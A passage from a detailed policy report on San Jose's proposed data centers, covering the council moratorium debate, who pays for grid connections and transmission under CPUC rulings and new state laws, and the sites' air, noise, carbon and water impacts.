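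Mahan had accepted Kaufman and Hutchins-Knowles's August argument that projects might be approved before the rules were, but he had not changed his mind about building data centers. His pause was to last about three weeks and end with a council vote, regardless of what had been studied by then. Cohen had moved further. In June he had said that pausing work with prospective developers "doesn't necessarily make sense," though a short halt on approvals is a narrower step than the pause he was rejecting.

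The groups gave the mayor little credit for the pause. Hutchins-Knowles said it was too short to study cumulative impacts or strengthen the standards, and that officials were "just making it look like they're listening." A speaker in August had said that a moratorium would reassure people that officials were listening. A three-week pause might have done so then, because it would have looked like the start of a longer one.

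By December Mahan was calling the standards among the strictest anywhere, while also saying "I think we can go further." According to The San Francisco Focal's *San Jose Residents March for Data Center Moratorium* (2026), which draws on a report by NBC Bay Area, he and some colleagues had proposed a ban on PFAS, long-lasting chemicals linked to health problems. He also pointed out that staff had held more than 50 community meetings in just over six months. Espinoza says he and his co-founder Jose Villa went to many of them, but that none of their suggestions appear in the standards.

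### The march of December 5

On Saturday, December 5, three days before the council was due to vote, People Over Data Centers led dozens of protesters about a mile from George Page Park to the Equinix campus on Great Oaks Boulevard. Mahan had celebrated the campus's new power supply there in January. The marchers wanted a moratorium, more say for residents, and studies of cumulative effects on health and the environment, according to The Santa Clara's *San Jose Residents March Against Data Centers* (2026).

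Irene Manzo Jacobs, who lives about a mile from the campus, said she had shopped beside it for years without knowing what it was. She believes the city deliberately keeps residents uninformed, though the 300-foot limit on mailed hearing notices may be enough to explain why she didn't know. Jacobs was also unhappy that speakers get only one minute each during the council's public comment periods. She said she had seen older residents cut off before they finished because they spoke slowly.

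The speakers included McHale, Espinoza, Villa and June Zhao of a service employees' union. Construction workers had praised the draft in October, so organized labor was divided. Mani Bekele, youth director of Silicon Valley Youth Climate Action, said the standards would only make it easier for companies to build, "with little to nothing in return." State Assemblymember Ash Kalra asked why the city was in such a hurry to act before the studies were finished.

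Two days later Campos, who had co-signed the November proposal, asked her colleagues for a further moratorium of 45 days. The moratorium needs eight of the council's eleven votes, and the council is due to consider both it and the standards at its December 8 meeting.

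## Would new data centers raise or lower residents' electricity bills?

PG&E expects new data centers to lower bills for everyone it serves. They could, but the saving would be small and would depend on rules the state is still writing. The city council has no say over those rules. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides who pays when a large customer connects to the grid, and it has been working on a general rule since late 2024.

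### How a large customer can lower other people's bills

Much of a household's electricity bill covers costs that stay about the same however much power people use, such as lines, substations and repairs. Regulators set rates that recover these fixed costs from all customers. If a new customer pays those rates and adds little to the total cost, everyone else's share falls.

Suppose a small utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a billion kilowatt-hours a year, so it has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover those costs. A data center then buys another 100 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility needs no new equipment to serve it, the charge drops to about 9.1 cents. If the utility has to spend an extra $10 million a year, the charge stays at 10 cents. If it has to spend more than that, the charge rises, and other customers pay part of the cost of serving the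 data center.

PG&E estimates that every 1,000 MW of new data center demand can help lower all its customers' bills by 1 to 2 percent. The City of San José repeated the figure when it announced the implementation agreement. The saving would be $2 to $4 on a monthly bill of $200 (500 kilowatt-hours at 40 cents each).

San Jose's data centers alone would probably produce a smaller saving than that. If they draw 430 to 640 MW, in line with the state forecast, bills would fall by 0.4 to 1.3 percent under the same estimate, or roughly $1 to $2.50 a month. PG&E would spread the saving over its whole territory, so people in Alviso would get no more of it than people in towns with no data centers.

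Other changes in PG&E's rates can easily outweigh a saving of this size. In November 2026 the CPUC approved a $456 million rate increase that will add about $6 to the average monthly bill from January, according to Focal News' *California Regulators Approve $456 Million PG&E Rate Hike Despite Consumer Concerns* (2026). Even if PG&E is right about data centers, residents' bills may still rise, but more slowly.

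The November increase raises $456 million a year and adds $6 to a monthly bill. At that ratio, the $2 to $4 reduction that PG&E estimates for every 1,000 MW would require roughly $150 million to $300 million a year. Data centers would have to pay that much more than it costs to serve them. The city's announcement explains the reasoning about fixed costs but does not show which upgrade costs, if any, PG&E subtracted.

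For bills to fall, the data centers also have to open and stay in operation. *PG&E says it has 12.7 GW in data center pipeline* (Penrod, 2026) reports that the 12,700 MW total had fluctuated over the previous year, which executives attributed to stricter vetting of projects. Stricter vetting should make the list more reliable, but a listed project is still far from being a paying customer. Nine years after the city approved the Equinix campus, it had power for only 40 percent of its approved size. If a utility builds for the full amount and the customer uses less than half, there is less revenue to cover the cost.

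Large data centers also pay lower rates than homes and shops. This is reasonable because many connect directly to high-voltage transmission lines and do not use local distribution wires, but it means they contribute less to fixed costs than one might expect from their electricity use. In a resolution on a connection for the developer Menlo Equities, the CPUC noted that such a customer could pay these lower rates while adding to the need for upgrades across the region.

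### Who pays if the customer leaves

The CPUC examined the risk to other customers in a San Jose case. Google wants a 250 MW connection at 5079 Disk Drive in Alviso, for a complex that the CPUC, but not the city, calls a data center. The CPUC's July draft, *Resolution E-5455* (2026), would approve the connection but slow the refunds to Google.

A customer like Google pays in advance for its own connection, here a switching station and underground lines. Once the site is running, PG&E refunds the money according to the revenue the customer brings in. PG&E uses a standard formula, the Base Annual Revenue Calculation, to estimate how much equipment the customer's current revenue would justify if it continued indefinitely. PG&E can refund that amount immediately. It then adds the refunded cost to its accounts, and customers in general pay it off through their rates. Utilities normally earn a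 regulated profit on such investments, so PG&E has some financial interest in refunding sooner.

Google's contract is confidential, so the CPUC uses a hypothetical customer that advances $50 million to PG&E to explain the problem. In its first year, the customer pays PG&E about $12 million for delivering its electricity. About $5 million of this is net revenue, the part that pays for transmission. Under the standard formula, PG&E could refund about $46 million at the end of that year, roughly nine times the net revenue. The customer could get the other $4 million later if its bills grew.

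If the customer stays for decades, the formula works as intended. It treats $46 million of equipment as costing about 11 percent of that, or $5 million, a year. The customer's net revenue covers this cost, but almost none of the $5 million is left to lower other people's bills. Any saving would have to come from whatever part of the other $7 million of the delivery bill pays for costs other customers share.

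If the customer leaves after two years, PG&E will have received $10 million in net revenue and refunded $46 million. Other customers have to cover the $36 million difference. Capping each year's refund at a percentage of that year's net revenue prevents this.

| Refund rule | Refunded after two years | Net revenue after two years | Result for other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | $46 million | $10 million | $36 million short |
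| Capped at 100 percent of net revenue | $10 million | $10 million | Even |
| Capped at 75 percent of net revenue | $7.5 million | $10 million | $2.5 million ahead |

Under either cap, the customer that leaves early bears the loss, which is $40 million with the 100 percent cap and $42.5 million with the 75 percent cap. A customer that stays gets all its money back, after 10 years with the 100 percent cap and a little over 13 with the 75 percent cap. The draft would therefore extend the period for claiming refunds from 10 years to 15.

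These sums leave out financing costs, which would increase the shortfall, and any exit charges in the contract, which would reduce it. Another customer might also take over the equipment. PG&E says it could expand or reconfigure Google's switching station to serve others.

Based on the November increase, a shortfall of $36 million would cost a typical household about 50 cents a month for a year. If twelve data centers left and each caused a shortfall that size, the total would be about $430 million, nearly as much as the November increase. Data centers may well leave in groups, because many of them depend on the same demand for AI. According to the CPUC, one shop closing barely affects PG&E's revenue because the utility connects thousands of ordinary customers a year, but it has few customers like Google and little experience of how much revenue they bring in over time.

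### The protest and PG&E's reply

The Public Advocates Office, a state body that represents utility customers, protested Google's terms in January 2026. It wanted refunds capped at 75 percent of net revenue and argued that the standard formula was designed for distribution customers, who pay different rates. CPUC's *Resolution E-5420* (2025) had already imposed that cap on a 90 MW connection in San Jose for the developer STACK. About a week after the protest, CPUC's *Resolution E-5439* (2026) imposed it on a 90 MW connection for Microsoft.

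The office also wanted tighter limits on which costs Google could get back. Google would build part of the connection, at a publicly estimated cost of $64 million to $137 million, and then hand it over to PG&E. The more of that cost counts as refundable, the more other customers could eventually have to pay. The office asked for a clear ceiling on refunds, with optional equipment kept separate and no refund for PG&E's own inspection work.

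PG&E replied that the CPUC had long approved the standard formula, and that neither the STACK decision nor the Microsoft decision, which was still a draft, set a precedent. It also said the contract already contained charges that would make Google pay the costs if its demand did not materialize. The public cannot check whether the contract contains these charges. Another protester, Imel Enterprises, asked for a redacted copy, but the draft denies the request because the terms are commercially sensitive.

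The draft mostly adopts the Public Advocates Office's position on the risk. It requires a separate ceiling for refundable costs and bars refunding the same work twice, though it allows refunds for reasonable inspection costs. But it caps refunds at 100 percent of net revenue instead of 75 percent.

The lower cap of 75 percent would have achieved little, although the higher cap looks like a concession to Google. Google's refundable advance is likely to be less than $80 million. To get $80 million back under the lower cap, Google would have to bring in about $107 million in net revenue, leaving other customers about $27 million ahead. The wider grid upgrades that the site depends on cost far more than that, so the draft deals with them separately.

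### Who pays for the Newark line?

Google's site would connect directly to one of LS Power's two new lines, which runs from Newark, in the East Bay, to Santa Clara. The line will cost about $1 billion, and regulators have capped LS Power's part at $813 million. Customers across California's main grid will pay for it through their rates. They will pay up to $102 million in the first year, falling to $41 million in the fortieth, for a total of roughly $2.8 billion over the 40 years.

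Because the cost is spread so widely, each household pays little for the line. The main grid delivers somewhat more than 200 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $102 million is about a twentieth of a cent per kilowatt-hour, or $3 a year for a household that uses 500 kilowatt-hours a month. But the CPUC's staff found that Google's site also depends on more than ten other significant upgrades in the South Bay, many of which are likely to cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. Ten more upgrades as expensive as the Newark line would raise that household's cost to more than $30 a year.

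PG&E argues that there is no basis for charging Google for any of this, because planners had identified the line as necessary before Google applied, LS Power is building it with or without Google, and thousands of homes and businesses will benefit. PG&E is right about the dates. *AI Energy Impacts* (Procos, 2026), a presentation by the director of Silicon Valley Power, traces the line to that utility's work in 2020 on a higher demand forecast. The operator of the main grid approved the line in March 2022, three years before Google applied.

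Data centers as a group are still a large part of the reason for the line. They use 55 percent of Santa Clara's electricity. In November 2024 the grid operator raised the line's planned capacity from 500 to 1,000 MW because the long-term demand forecast for the San Jose area had risen from 2,100 MW to around 3,400 MW. It attributed most of the increase to data centers. PG&E's argument would apply to almost any one data center, since a line this large would probably be built without any single customer. If the argument were applied to all of them, none would pay for the extra capacity they need together.

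The draft gives two rough estimates of Google's share of the line's cost but does not establish whose demand made the line necessary. Google would use a quarter of the line's capacity, and a quarter of $1 billion is $250 million. Its demand is about a fifth of the forecast growth, and a fifth of LS Power's $813 million is about $163 million. Both amounts are at least twice the advance Google is likely to get back, and neither includes the other upgrades.

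Charging Google the full amount on top of its normal rates could be unfair too, because part of those rates pays for transmission lines. A fair charge would have to account for that, for instance by treating the money as a loan that PG&E repays while Google stays connected. The draft leaves the method to Rule 30, the CPUC's general rule for large customers, and requires PG&E to update Google's contract within 60 days of the next decision on that rule.

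Google's final terms may differ from those in the July draft. The item was back on the CPUC's agenda for October 29, according to Michael Cade's newsletter, *California Regulatory Intelligence*.

### Rule 30 and the new state laws

PG&E proposed Rule 30 in November 2024 to set standard terms for customers that connect directly to transmission lines. In July 2025, the CPUC allowed an interim version, under which new customers pay the initial cost of their transmission facilities and get no refunds until the CPUC makes a final decision. Google's special contract lets it get refunds without waiting for that decision. The Public Advocates Office suggested moving Google to the interim rule if the CPUC would not change the contract, but PG&E objected that this would delay the project.

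The interim rule would not have settled who pays for the Newark line either. Under PG&E's wording, a customer must lend the full cost of network upgrades that are "solely caused and triggered" by its request. A line that serves many customers does not meet that condition.

The final rule has taken longer than planned. The CPUC held hearings in September 2025 and again in April 2026, after asking for more evidence on who causes costs and who should pay them. In June, federal regulators preliminarily found that the transmission rates and terms on California's main grid do too little to stop large customers from shifting costs to others. The CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Seeking Comments on Proceeding Status* (2026) then reopened the record to accept comments on the federal order until September 4.

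Meanwhile, the legislature decided some of the same questions. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed seven bills meant to make data centers cover their own costs (LAist, *Newsom clamps down on California data centers*, 2026). The main one for connections is SB 886 (CalMatters Digital Democracy, *SB 886*, 2026). It caps refunds at 75 percent of annual net transmission revenue. It also requires a data center to pay an exit fee if it leaves within ten years or uses much less power than planned. The fee should at least cover the revenue the utility expected over those ten years but did not receive.

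In the CPUC's example, a customer that left after two years would owe an exit fee of at least $40 million, counting only the net revenue expected over the remaining eight years. The fee and the cap together should protect other customers well. The cap is more reliable because PG&E already has the money, whereas a bankrupt developer may never pay the fee.

SB 886 applies only to data centers that sign new agreements for transmission service on or after January 1, 2027. Google, Microsoft and STACK signed theirs earlier, so for their projects, other customers depend on the CPUC's terms for protection. Projects that haven't signed, which probably include the Prologis campus, should come under the law if they connect at transmission level. The CPUC has until January 1, 2028 to write the detailed rules, but utilities can sign individual contracts before then if the terms are consistent with the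 law.

The law also tells the CPUC to charge data centers for shared network upgrades, but only as far as federal law permits. That limit could be important because PG&E expects most of Google's new transmission equipment to come under federal jurisdiction, and federal regulators have already approved the caps on what customers pay for the Newark line. California has therefore done more to keep others from paying for a connection that a data center abandons than to settle who pays for shared lines.

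Wildfire prevention and damage could also affect household bills, because utilities usually recover these costs from customers on local power lines. An earlier version of SB 886 would have made data centers pay a reasonable share, but the final text omits this requirement. Other bills seem to have taken it up. Lawrence (2026) reports in *California tightens oversight of data center energy use, grid costs* that the signed package aims to make data centers bear more of these costs.

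PG&E's estimate of 1 to 2 percent is based on sharing the cost of the grid, but the price of the electricity itself can rise for everyone if demand grows faster than supply. The city's supplier, San José Clean Energy, could also lose money if it signed long contracts for data centers that never opened. A companion law, AB 2383, makes data centers responsible for the cost of the additional generation they need, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). They can reduce that cost by installing emission-free power on site. Another law, SB 1168, requires them to pay a proportionate share of the cost of power bought to serve them (GovBuddy, 2026). If the CPUC enforces these laws strictly, the risk to households should be fairly small.

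### What has happened to bills so far

California passed these laws before the state had studied how data centers affect prices. In 2025 State Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 57 to regulate the industry, but after what his office calls intense pressure from developers, the bill was reduced to requiring a study of the question. Newsom proposed full funding for the study in the 2026–27 budget, and Padilla planned to ask the CPUC to speed it up.

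Santa Clara, which has 58 data centers, has cheaper power, as one would expect if data centers were covering much of the fixed cost. They use 55 percent of the city's electricity but account for 51 percent of the utility's sales. If "sales" means revenue, data centers pay about 15 percent less per kilowatt-hour than everyone else.

Santa Clara has both many data centers and low rates, but its rates would probably be lower than PG&E's even without the data centers. Its utility has no shareholders and covers only 19 square miles, while PG&E maintains lines through forests and mountains across much of the state. Santa Clara also has more than five times as much electricity demand per square mile as San Jose, so the cost of each mile of wire is spread over more sales. The utility is now spending over $459 million to roughly double its capacity, largely for big industrial customers. Its rates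 after that expansion will be better evidence of how data centers affect bills than its rates today.

### Mahan's proposed fund

Mahan has proposed a fund to cut residents' bills. The money from a local fund would go to people who live near the data centers, while the saving PG&E predicts would be spread over its whole territory. The fund also would not have to wait for Rule 30. How much it could lower bills depends on who pays into it and which households qualify.

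San Jose has about 970,000 residents, or roughly 320,000 households at three people each. A 99 MW data center is expected to generate $3.5 million to $6.4 million a year in taxes. If all of that went into the fund, each household would get $11 to $20 a year. If the city's data centers drew 430 to 640 MW, they would generate $15 million to $41 million a year, and distributing all of it would give each household about $47 to $128. That is several times the $10 to $31 a year that PG&E's estimate implies for the same demand.

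The city is unlikely to give away all that revenue, since paying for public services is one of its main reasons for wanting data centers. A fund that received a tenth of it would give each household about $5 to $13 a year. Limiting the fund to people who struggle with their bills would make better use of a small amount. Sharing the taxes from one 99 MW site among 50,000 low-income households would give each of them $70 to $128.

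Developers could instead pay into the fund on top of their taxes, as a condition of approval. The city would then keep its tax revenue, and residents would have a stronger reason to accept a data center nearby. But a payment large enough to matter to 320,000 households would be expensive for the developer. Taking $10 a month off every bill would cost about $38 million a year, several times what the city expects to collect in taxes from a 99 MW site.

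If the money came out of existing taxes, the council would have to choose between the fund and other spending. Mahan said the Equinix site could pay for 12 police officers. Putting that money into the fund instead would lower each household's bill by about 65 cents a month.

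## What would they do to air, noise and water?

Exhaust and noise mainly affect the people who live closest to a data center, and lower bills would not make up for them. The harm depends heavily on a site's generators, its cooling system and its distance from homes. Microsoft's data center in Alviso, for which the state made detailed forecasts, should add little pollution on an ordinary day. A long power cut could cause more, because every data center in the area might start its generators at once.

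### What backup generators emit

Backup generators burn diesel or natural gas. Their exhaust contains nitrogen oxides, carbon monoxide, unburned fuel vapors and particles fine enough to reach the lungs. Nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, irritates the airways and can make asthma worse. In sunlight, nitrogen oxides also help form ozone and more fine particles, often some distance downwind.

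Diesel exhaust contains more than 40 toxic substances and is likely to cause cancer, according to the California Energy Commission's *San Jose Data Center Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2021), its review of the Microsoft site. Regulators have set no safe level for most of these substances. Instead, they estimate how many extra cancers would occur if a million people breathed a site's pollution for decades.

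Because generators have short exhaust stacks, their fumes don't rise far. The pollution is therefore worst at or near the site's fence and thins out quickly with distance.

State rules let a diesel backup generator run for up to 50 hours a year for tests and maintenance, with no limit in an emergency. Since December 2020, the Bay Area's air district has also expected large new diesel engines to meet Tier 4, the strictest federal exhaust standard, which usually requires a particle filter and a catalyst that removes nitrogen oxides. The district refuses a permit if the toxic emissions would exceed its risk limits, which include 10 extra cancers per million people.

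A site that could emit more than 10 tons of nitrogen oxides a year also needs offsets, which are lasting cuts in pollution elsewhere. The district supplies them for sites below 35 tons, and sites above that have to find their own. Offsets help the region, but they may not help the people who live near the site.

Sites with diesel generators can exceed the district's thresholds even in normal use. In one environmental review, the City of San José estimated that such a project would emit 107 pounds of nitrogen oxides a day, about twice the threshold of 54 pounds. For a data center with a similar problem, the city limited all the generators together to 480 permitted hours in any 12 months. Spread over the 39 engines planned at Great Oaks, that would be about 12 hours each, a quarter of what state rules allow. Limiting tests is an inexpensive way to cut routine pollution, as long as the generators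 still start when needed.

### Microsoft's generators in Alviso

Microsoft chose natural gas for nearly all its backup power. The plan has 224 gas generators of 0.45 MW each, with catalysts to clean the exhaust, and two diesel generators for the administrative areas. By May 2026 the air district had authorized 140 of the gas generators, according to CEQAnet's *San Jose Data Center* (2026), a notice in the state's database of environmental reviews.

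The state's forecasts assume that each gas generator runs for 509 hours a year, with 9 hours for tests and maintenance and 500 for powering the data center to relieve the grid when electricity is short. This is probably far too high for a normal year, because the PG&E program that Microsoft planned to join never called on its members for more than 28 hours a year from 2009 to 2021.

Even with 509 hours, the forecasts are below the air district's thresholds.

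| Microsoft site | Forecast | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides, tons a year | 3.8 | 10 |
| Fine particles, tons a year | 0.3 | 10 |
| Organic gases, tons a year | 5.1 | 10 |
| Extra cancers per million at the nearest home, from operation | 0.30 | 10 |
| Extra cancers per million at the nearest home, from construction | 4.13 | 10 |

Using gas instead of diesel greatly reduces emissions of nitrogen oxides. The two diesel generators would emit 0.47 tons running 42 hours each, while the 224 gas generators would emit 2.22 tons running 509 hours each. For the same amount of electricity, the diesel engines would emit about 150 times as much as the gas engines. That comparison assumes the diesel engines' catalysts do not work properly during short tests, when they may not have time to warm up. The gap would be smaller on longer runs.

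Building Microsoft's site would create a higher cancer risk for the nearest residents than running it for 30 years, because construction machinery burns diesel. Both risks are small by the district's standards, but requiring cleaner construction equipment might do more for the neighbors than tightening the limits on the site's gas generators.

Brief peaks come closer to the legal limits. If all the generators ran at full power for an hour, nitrogen dioxide at the worst spot outside the site could reach 93 percent of the federal standard, with more than half of that already in the air. Fine particles at the fence could rise by 3.1 micrograms per cubic meter over a day, well above the 1.2 at which federal regulators consider that an increase needs closer study. The nearest homes, in neighboring Milpitas, are about 1,650 feet to the south, and the increase in that direction would fall below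 1.2 within 1,000 feet.

The Microsoft forecasts look good largely because of the site's distance from homes, so they are little help in predicting the effects of a diesel site across the street from them.

### When the power fails

None of these forecasts includes pollution from generators running in emergencies. The air district had asked the Energy Commission to study emergency use and supplied records of data centers running generators for reasons other than tests between September 2019 and September 2020. Commission staff calculated that each engine ran an average of about five hours per event. They still declined to forecast the pollution because they would have had to guess when an outage would happen and how long it would last.

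Staff had a point about how often outages happen, because those 13 months included severe wildfires, grid emergencies and deliberate shutoffs by PG&E to prevent fires, which made them a poor guide to a typical year. But planners can work out the effects of a five-hour outage without knowing when one will happen.

If a 99 MW site lost power for five hours while running at its maximum, gas generators would emit about 43 pounds of nitrogen oxides at the rates in the Microsoft review. Diesel generators would emit about three tons if they polluted as much as Microsoft's diesel engines are expected to during tests. That is nearly as much as Microsoft's whole site would emit in a year of normal use. Modern catalysts would reduce the diesel emissions a lot once they warmed up, but older engines without them might emit close to three tons.

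When the air district decides whether a site can use the district's own supply of offsets, it assumes each generator will run for 100 hours a year in emergencies. But it bases the amount of offsets only on testing and maintenance. Developers therefore get little credit under this rule for replacing generators that are dirty in a long outage with cleaner ones, beyond what the district already requires.

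### Carbon emissions

A data center's electricity normally causes far more carbon emissions than its generators. Commission staff estimated that Microsoft's site would use 867,240 megawatt-hours a year if it drew 99 MW constantly. With PG&E's average power supply in 2018, that would cause about 81,000 metric tons of carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases, equal to 1.5 percent of San Jose's total emissions in 2019. The City of San José's project page, *San Jose Data Center*, gives an expected load of 77 MW, which would reduce emissions to about 63,000 metric tons.

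If San Jose's data centers draw a total of 430 to 640 MW, in line with the state forecast, the same calculation gives emissions of about 350,000 to 520,000 tons a year. That is 6 to 10 percent of the city's 2019 emissions and would make its climate targets noticeably harder to meet.

These estimates depend on unusually clean electricity. In 2019 PG&E reported that its standard supply was 44 percent nuclear, 27 percent large hydroelectric and 29 percent renewable. The standard supply from San José Clean Energy, the city's supplier, was 46 percent renewable and 31 percent large hydroelectric in 2021, with the rest from nuclear plants and sources it could not trace. It also sold a fully renewable option. Microsoft offered to buy from the city's supplier but did not commit to that option, so staff recommended requiring electricity at least as clean as the renewable option. When the city approved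 the site in 2025, it required the review's mitigation measures, according to CEQAnet's *Addendum to the San José Data Center Final Environmental Impact Report* (2025).

A data center can add emissions even if it buys renewable power. If the power comes from an existing solar farm, other customers get less of it, and gas plants, which supplied 34 percent of California's electricity in 2019, may have to make up the difference. A modern gas plant emits roughly 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. If gas plants met all of Microsoft's demand, they would emit about 350,000 tons a year, more than four times the staff estimate.

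The true figure is probably in between. It should fall over time, since state law requires 60 percent of retail electricity to be renewable by 2030 and all of it to be renewable or carbon-free by 2045. A requirement to pay for new clean power plants would do more for the climate than a requirement to buy power from existing ones.

The generators were the part of the project that exceeded the air district's greenhouse gas threshold of 10,000 tons a year. Running each for 509 hours would emit about 33,600 tons. Staff recommended that Microsoft use only renewable fuels, because the district does not count the carbon dioxide from burning them. But if the generators ran for nine hours of tests and 28 hours of grid support, they would emit only about 2,400 tons even on ordinary gas. The fuel rule would probably cut emissions by much less than the official figures suggest, and it would not make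 the exhaust cleaner for people nearby.

### Noise from fans and generators

The main sources of noise at a data center are fans, pumps and chillers, which hum fairly steadily day and night, and generators, which are much louder but run only occasionally. Engineers usually measure this noise in A-weighted decibels (dBA), a scale adjusted to human hearing. Most people can just notice a change of 3 dBA, and an increase of 10 dBA makes a sound seem about twice as loud.

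Commission staff estimated that the Microsoft site would produce 71.5 dBA at 100 feet, roughly as loud as a vacuum cleaner, if the cooling equipment and every generator ran at once. Sound from a compact source drops by about 6 dBA each time the distance doubles, which gives 47 dBA at homes 1,600 feet away. Buildings in between would reduce that to about 44 dBA, well under the city's nighttime limit of 55.

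Staff then compared the 44 dBA with a daytime background of 41 and concluded that the increase would be 3 dBA or less. This is a mistake, because the new sound adds to the background instead of replacing it. Together they come to about 46 dBA, an increase of nearly 5. That is still below the limit, but residents would be more likely to notice it than staff suggested. On an ordinary night the generators would be off, so the site would be quieter, but the background probably would be too.

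Noise could be a problem for homes much closer to a site of this size. With no walls or buildings in the way, the same equipment would produce about 62 dBA at 300 feet and stay above 55 dBA out to about 670 feet. The downtown proposals would put apartments on the same sites as data centers, and a mobile home park sits near 300 Holger Way. Smaller sites make less noise, and developers can add barriers and quieter fans, but the Microsoft forecast is no reason to assume that these homes will be quiet.

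All these numbers are forecasts, and Microsoft's site was still under construction in early December 2026. San Jose already has about 20 operating data centers, so the city could measure the noise outside them at night and compare it with the forecasts made before they were built.

### The claims about infrasound

Residents also worry about infrasound, which is sound below about 20 hertz, generally too low for people to hear. The Santa Clara lists "harmful infrasound" among residents' main concerns but gives no measurements or medical evidence. Large fans and engines can produce some infrasound, as can traffic and wind, so finding it near a data center would not by itself show harm. In experiments with recorded or simulated wind turbine noise, inaudible infrasound has mostly shown no effect on sleep or symptoms. Researchers have studied infrasound from data centers much less.

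The Microsoft noise forecast can't settle the question because it uses A-weighted decibels, which discount low frequencies so heavily that a 10-hertz sound counts as about 70 decibels quieter than it is. Testing the claim would require unweighted measurements at different frequencies, ideally inside homes and with the data center both on and off.

The same measurements would pick up audible low-pitched sound, which seems a more likely cause of complaints than infrasound. The hum of fans, transformers and engines passes through walls more easily than higher-pitched noise and can disturb sleep even when the dBA reading is low. Some residents who blame infrasound may be hearing this hum. If so, their noise complaint is legitimate even if the claim about infrasound is wrong.

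### Cooling with air or water

The main choice in a cooling system is whether to get rid of the servers' heat by evaporating water.

| Method | Water use | Electricity use | Example in San Jose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air cooling | Very little | Higher, especially on hot days | Great Oaks and Trade Zone |
| Closed loop with dry radiators | Little after the first fill | Higher, especially on hot days | None identified on the city's list |
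| Evaporation of drinking water | High | Lower | Rue Ferrari |
| Evaporation of recycled water | High, but little of it drinkable | Lower, apart from treatment and pumping | Microsoft |

In closed-loop cooling, the same liquid keeps circulating past the servers, but it still has to lose its heat somewhere. Microsoft's closed-loop system also uses evaporation when the outdoor temperature is above 75 degrees Fahrenheit. Residents who are promised closed-loop cooling therefore still need to know how the site cools the loop to judge how much water it will use.

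None of the three data centers on the city's approved list relies on drinking water for cooling, but the 49 MW research building planned on Rue Ferrari would. The city classes that building as a large energy-use project. The City of San José's *5853 Rue Ferrari Project* describes a plan to convert a warehouse and add evaporative chillers. The city expects the building to use 26,360 gallons of drinking water a day.

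Rue Ferrari would use as much water as about 125 three-person households, assuming each person uses 70 gallons a day, which is reasonable for urban California. The city estimates that this would increase demand on the local water company by 0.017 percent, which it considers acceptable. Rue Ferrari's maximum power draw would match the average electricity use of about 72,000 homes.

The figure is surprisingly low for a building of that size. Evaporating a gallon of water removes about 2.5 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 49 MW of heat entirely by evaporation would take about 460,000 gallons a day. Either Rue Ferrari will use evaporation for only a small part of its cooling, or it will usually run far below its maximum. More evaporative cooling or a heavier load could raise water use several times over without changing the building's listed size. A limit on water use would protect the supply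 better than an estimate made before the building opens.

If all San Jose's data centers used as much water per megawatt as Rue Ferrari, 430 to 640 MW would need about 230,000 to 340,000 gallons a day, the amount used by 1,100 to 1,600 households, or well under 1 percent of those in the city. The data centers would need much more if they relied on evaporation for most of their cooling. Daily averages also don't reflect the peaks in demand during hot weather, often when water is short.

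Dry cooling avoids evaporation but uses more electricity. If it raised Rue Ferrari's electricity use by 1 percent at full load, the extra power would be enough for about 700 homes, while the water saved would be enough for 125 households. That might still be worthwhile in a drought, since utilities can bring in power from elsewhere more easily than water. But the extra electricity demand would come mostly on hot afternoons, when the grid is under the most strain.

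The state's 100 MW threshold may also encourage developers to use water for cooling. Microsoft's 99 MW maximum covers cooling as well as servers, so the company can use any power it saves through evaporative cooling for computing. A site with power to spare would gain less from evaporation.

Recycled water avoids much of this trade-off. It is treated wastewater, most of which would otherwise flow into San Francisco Bay, and Microsoft's site is close to the plant that produces it. But recycled water also irrigates parks and supplies other industries, and with further purification it could add to the drinking supply. If data centers take a large share under long contracts, the city may have less for those uses later.

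The city's July list gives no cooling method for the six data centers then under review. Three of them include water tanks, which could be for cooling, firefighting or both. Residents would have to wait for the environmental reviews to learn how much drinking water these projects will use.

### Wastewater and PFAS

When water evaporates, its minerals stay behind. Operators have to drain some of the concentrated water and replace it, or scale builds up and damages the equipment. If they let the minerals reach five times their original concentration, they drain a fifth of the water they take in. For Rue Ferrari, that would be about 5,300 gallons a day if all its water went to cooling.

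The drained water normally goes to the sewer. It contains salts, plus chemicals that operators add to prevent corrosion, scale and bacteria. Ordinary treatment plants remove little of the salt, so many evaporative systems could gradually make the area's recycled water saltier and less useful for irrigation. Air-cooled sites avoid this problem almost entirely. Their closed loops may contain antifreeze, but workers drain them only occasionally.

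Mahan and some colleagues have proposed banning PFAS, a large group of long-lasting chemicals. In data centers, PFAS are found mainly in some refrigerants, the fluids inside chillers and air conditioners, and in some liquids that cool servers by boiling directly on the chips. The cooling water itself does not need PFAS.

Microsoft plans to use 1,396 pounds of R-410A, a common refrigerant, for the administrative areas and for cooling generators. Commission staff assumed that up to 20 percent, or 279 pounds, could leak each year. Half of R-410A by weight is a gas that counts as PFAS under a broad international definition but not under some narrower American ones. Whether a city ban on PFAS would cover ordinary air conditioners therefore depends on its wording.

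The leaks mostly go into the air, so they do not directly contaminate a neighborhood's drinking water. Some refrigerants later break down into trifluoroacetic acid, a very persistent chemical that rain carries into rivers and groundwater. Scientists know much less about its health effects than about those of the best-known PFAS. R-410A is also a powerful greenhouse gas. The estimated leaks would have the same warming effect as 264 metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, a tiny amount compared with the emissions from the site's electricity.

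Recycled water can bring in PFAS too, because wastewater contains small amounts from homes and businesses and standard treatment does not remove them well. Most of these chemicals stay behind when cooling water evaporates, so the water a data center drains has a higher concentration of them even if the data center adds none. Banning PFAS in equipment would not change this. The city would have to test both the recycled water and the cooling systems' discharge.

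### The case for studying Alviso as a whole

State law already requires part of the combined study that Alviso residents want. An environmental impact report must consider past, present and probable future projects nearby, either by listing them or using forecasts in an adopted plan. A weaker rule limits some exemptions, which a city can't use if a series of similar projects in the same place would together have a significant effect.

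A project can pass review even where pollution is already above the threshold, as Microsoft's did. At the office of a youth charity 0.7 miles east of the site, fine particles from nearby sources were estimated at 1.37 micrograms per cubic meter, above the threshold of 0.8. Major roads and railways accounted for 1.27 of that, and Microsoft for 0.0048. Staff called Microsoft's share "essentially zero" and concluded that the company did not need to do anything about it.

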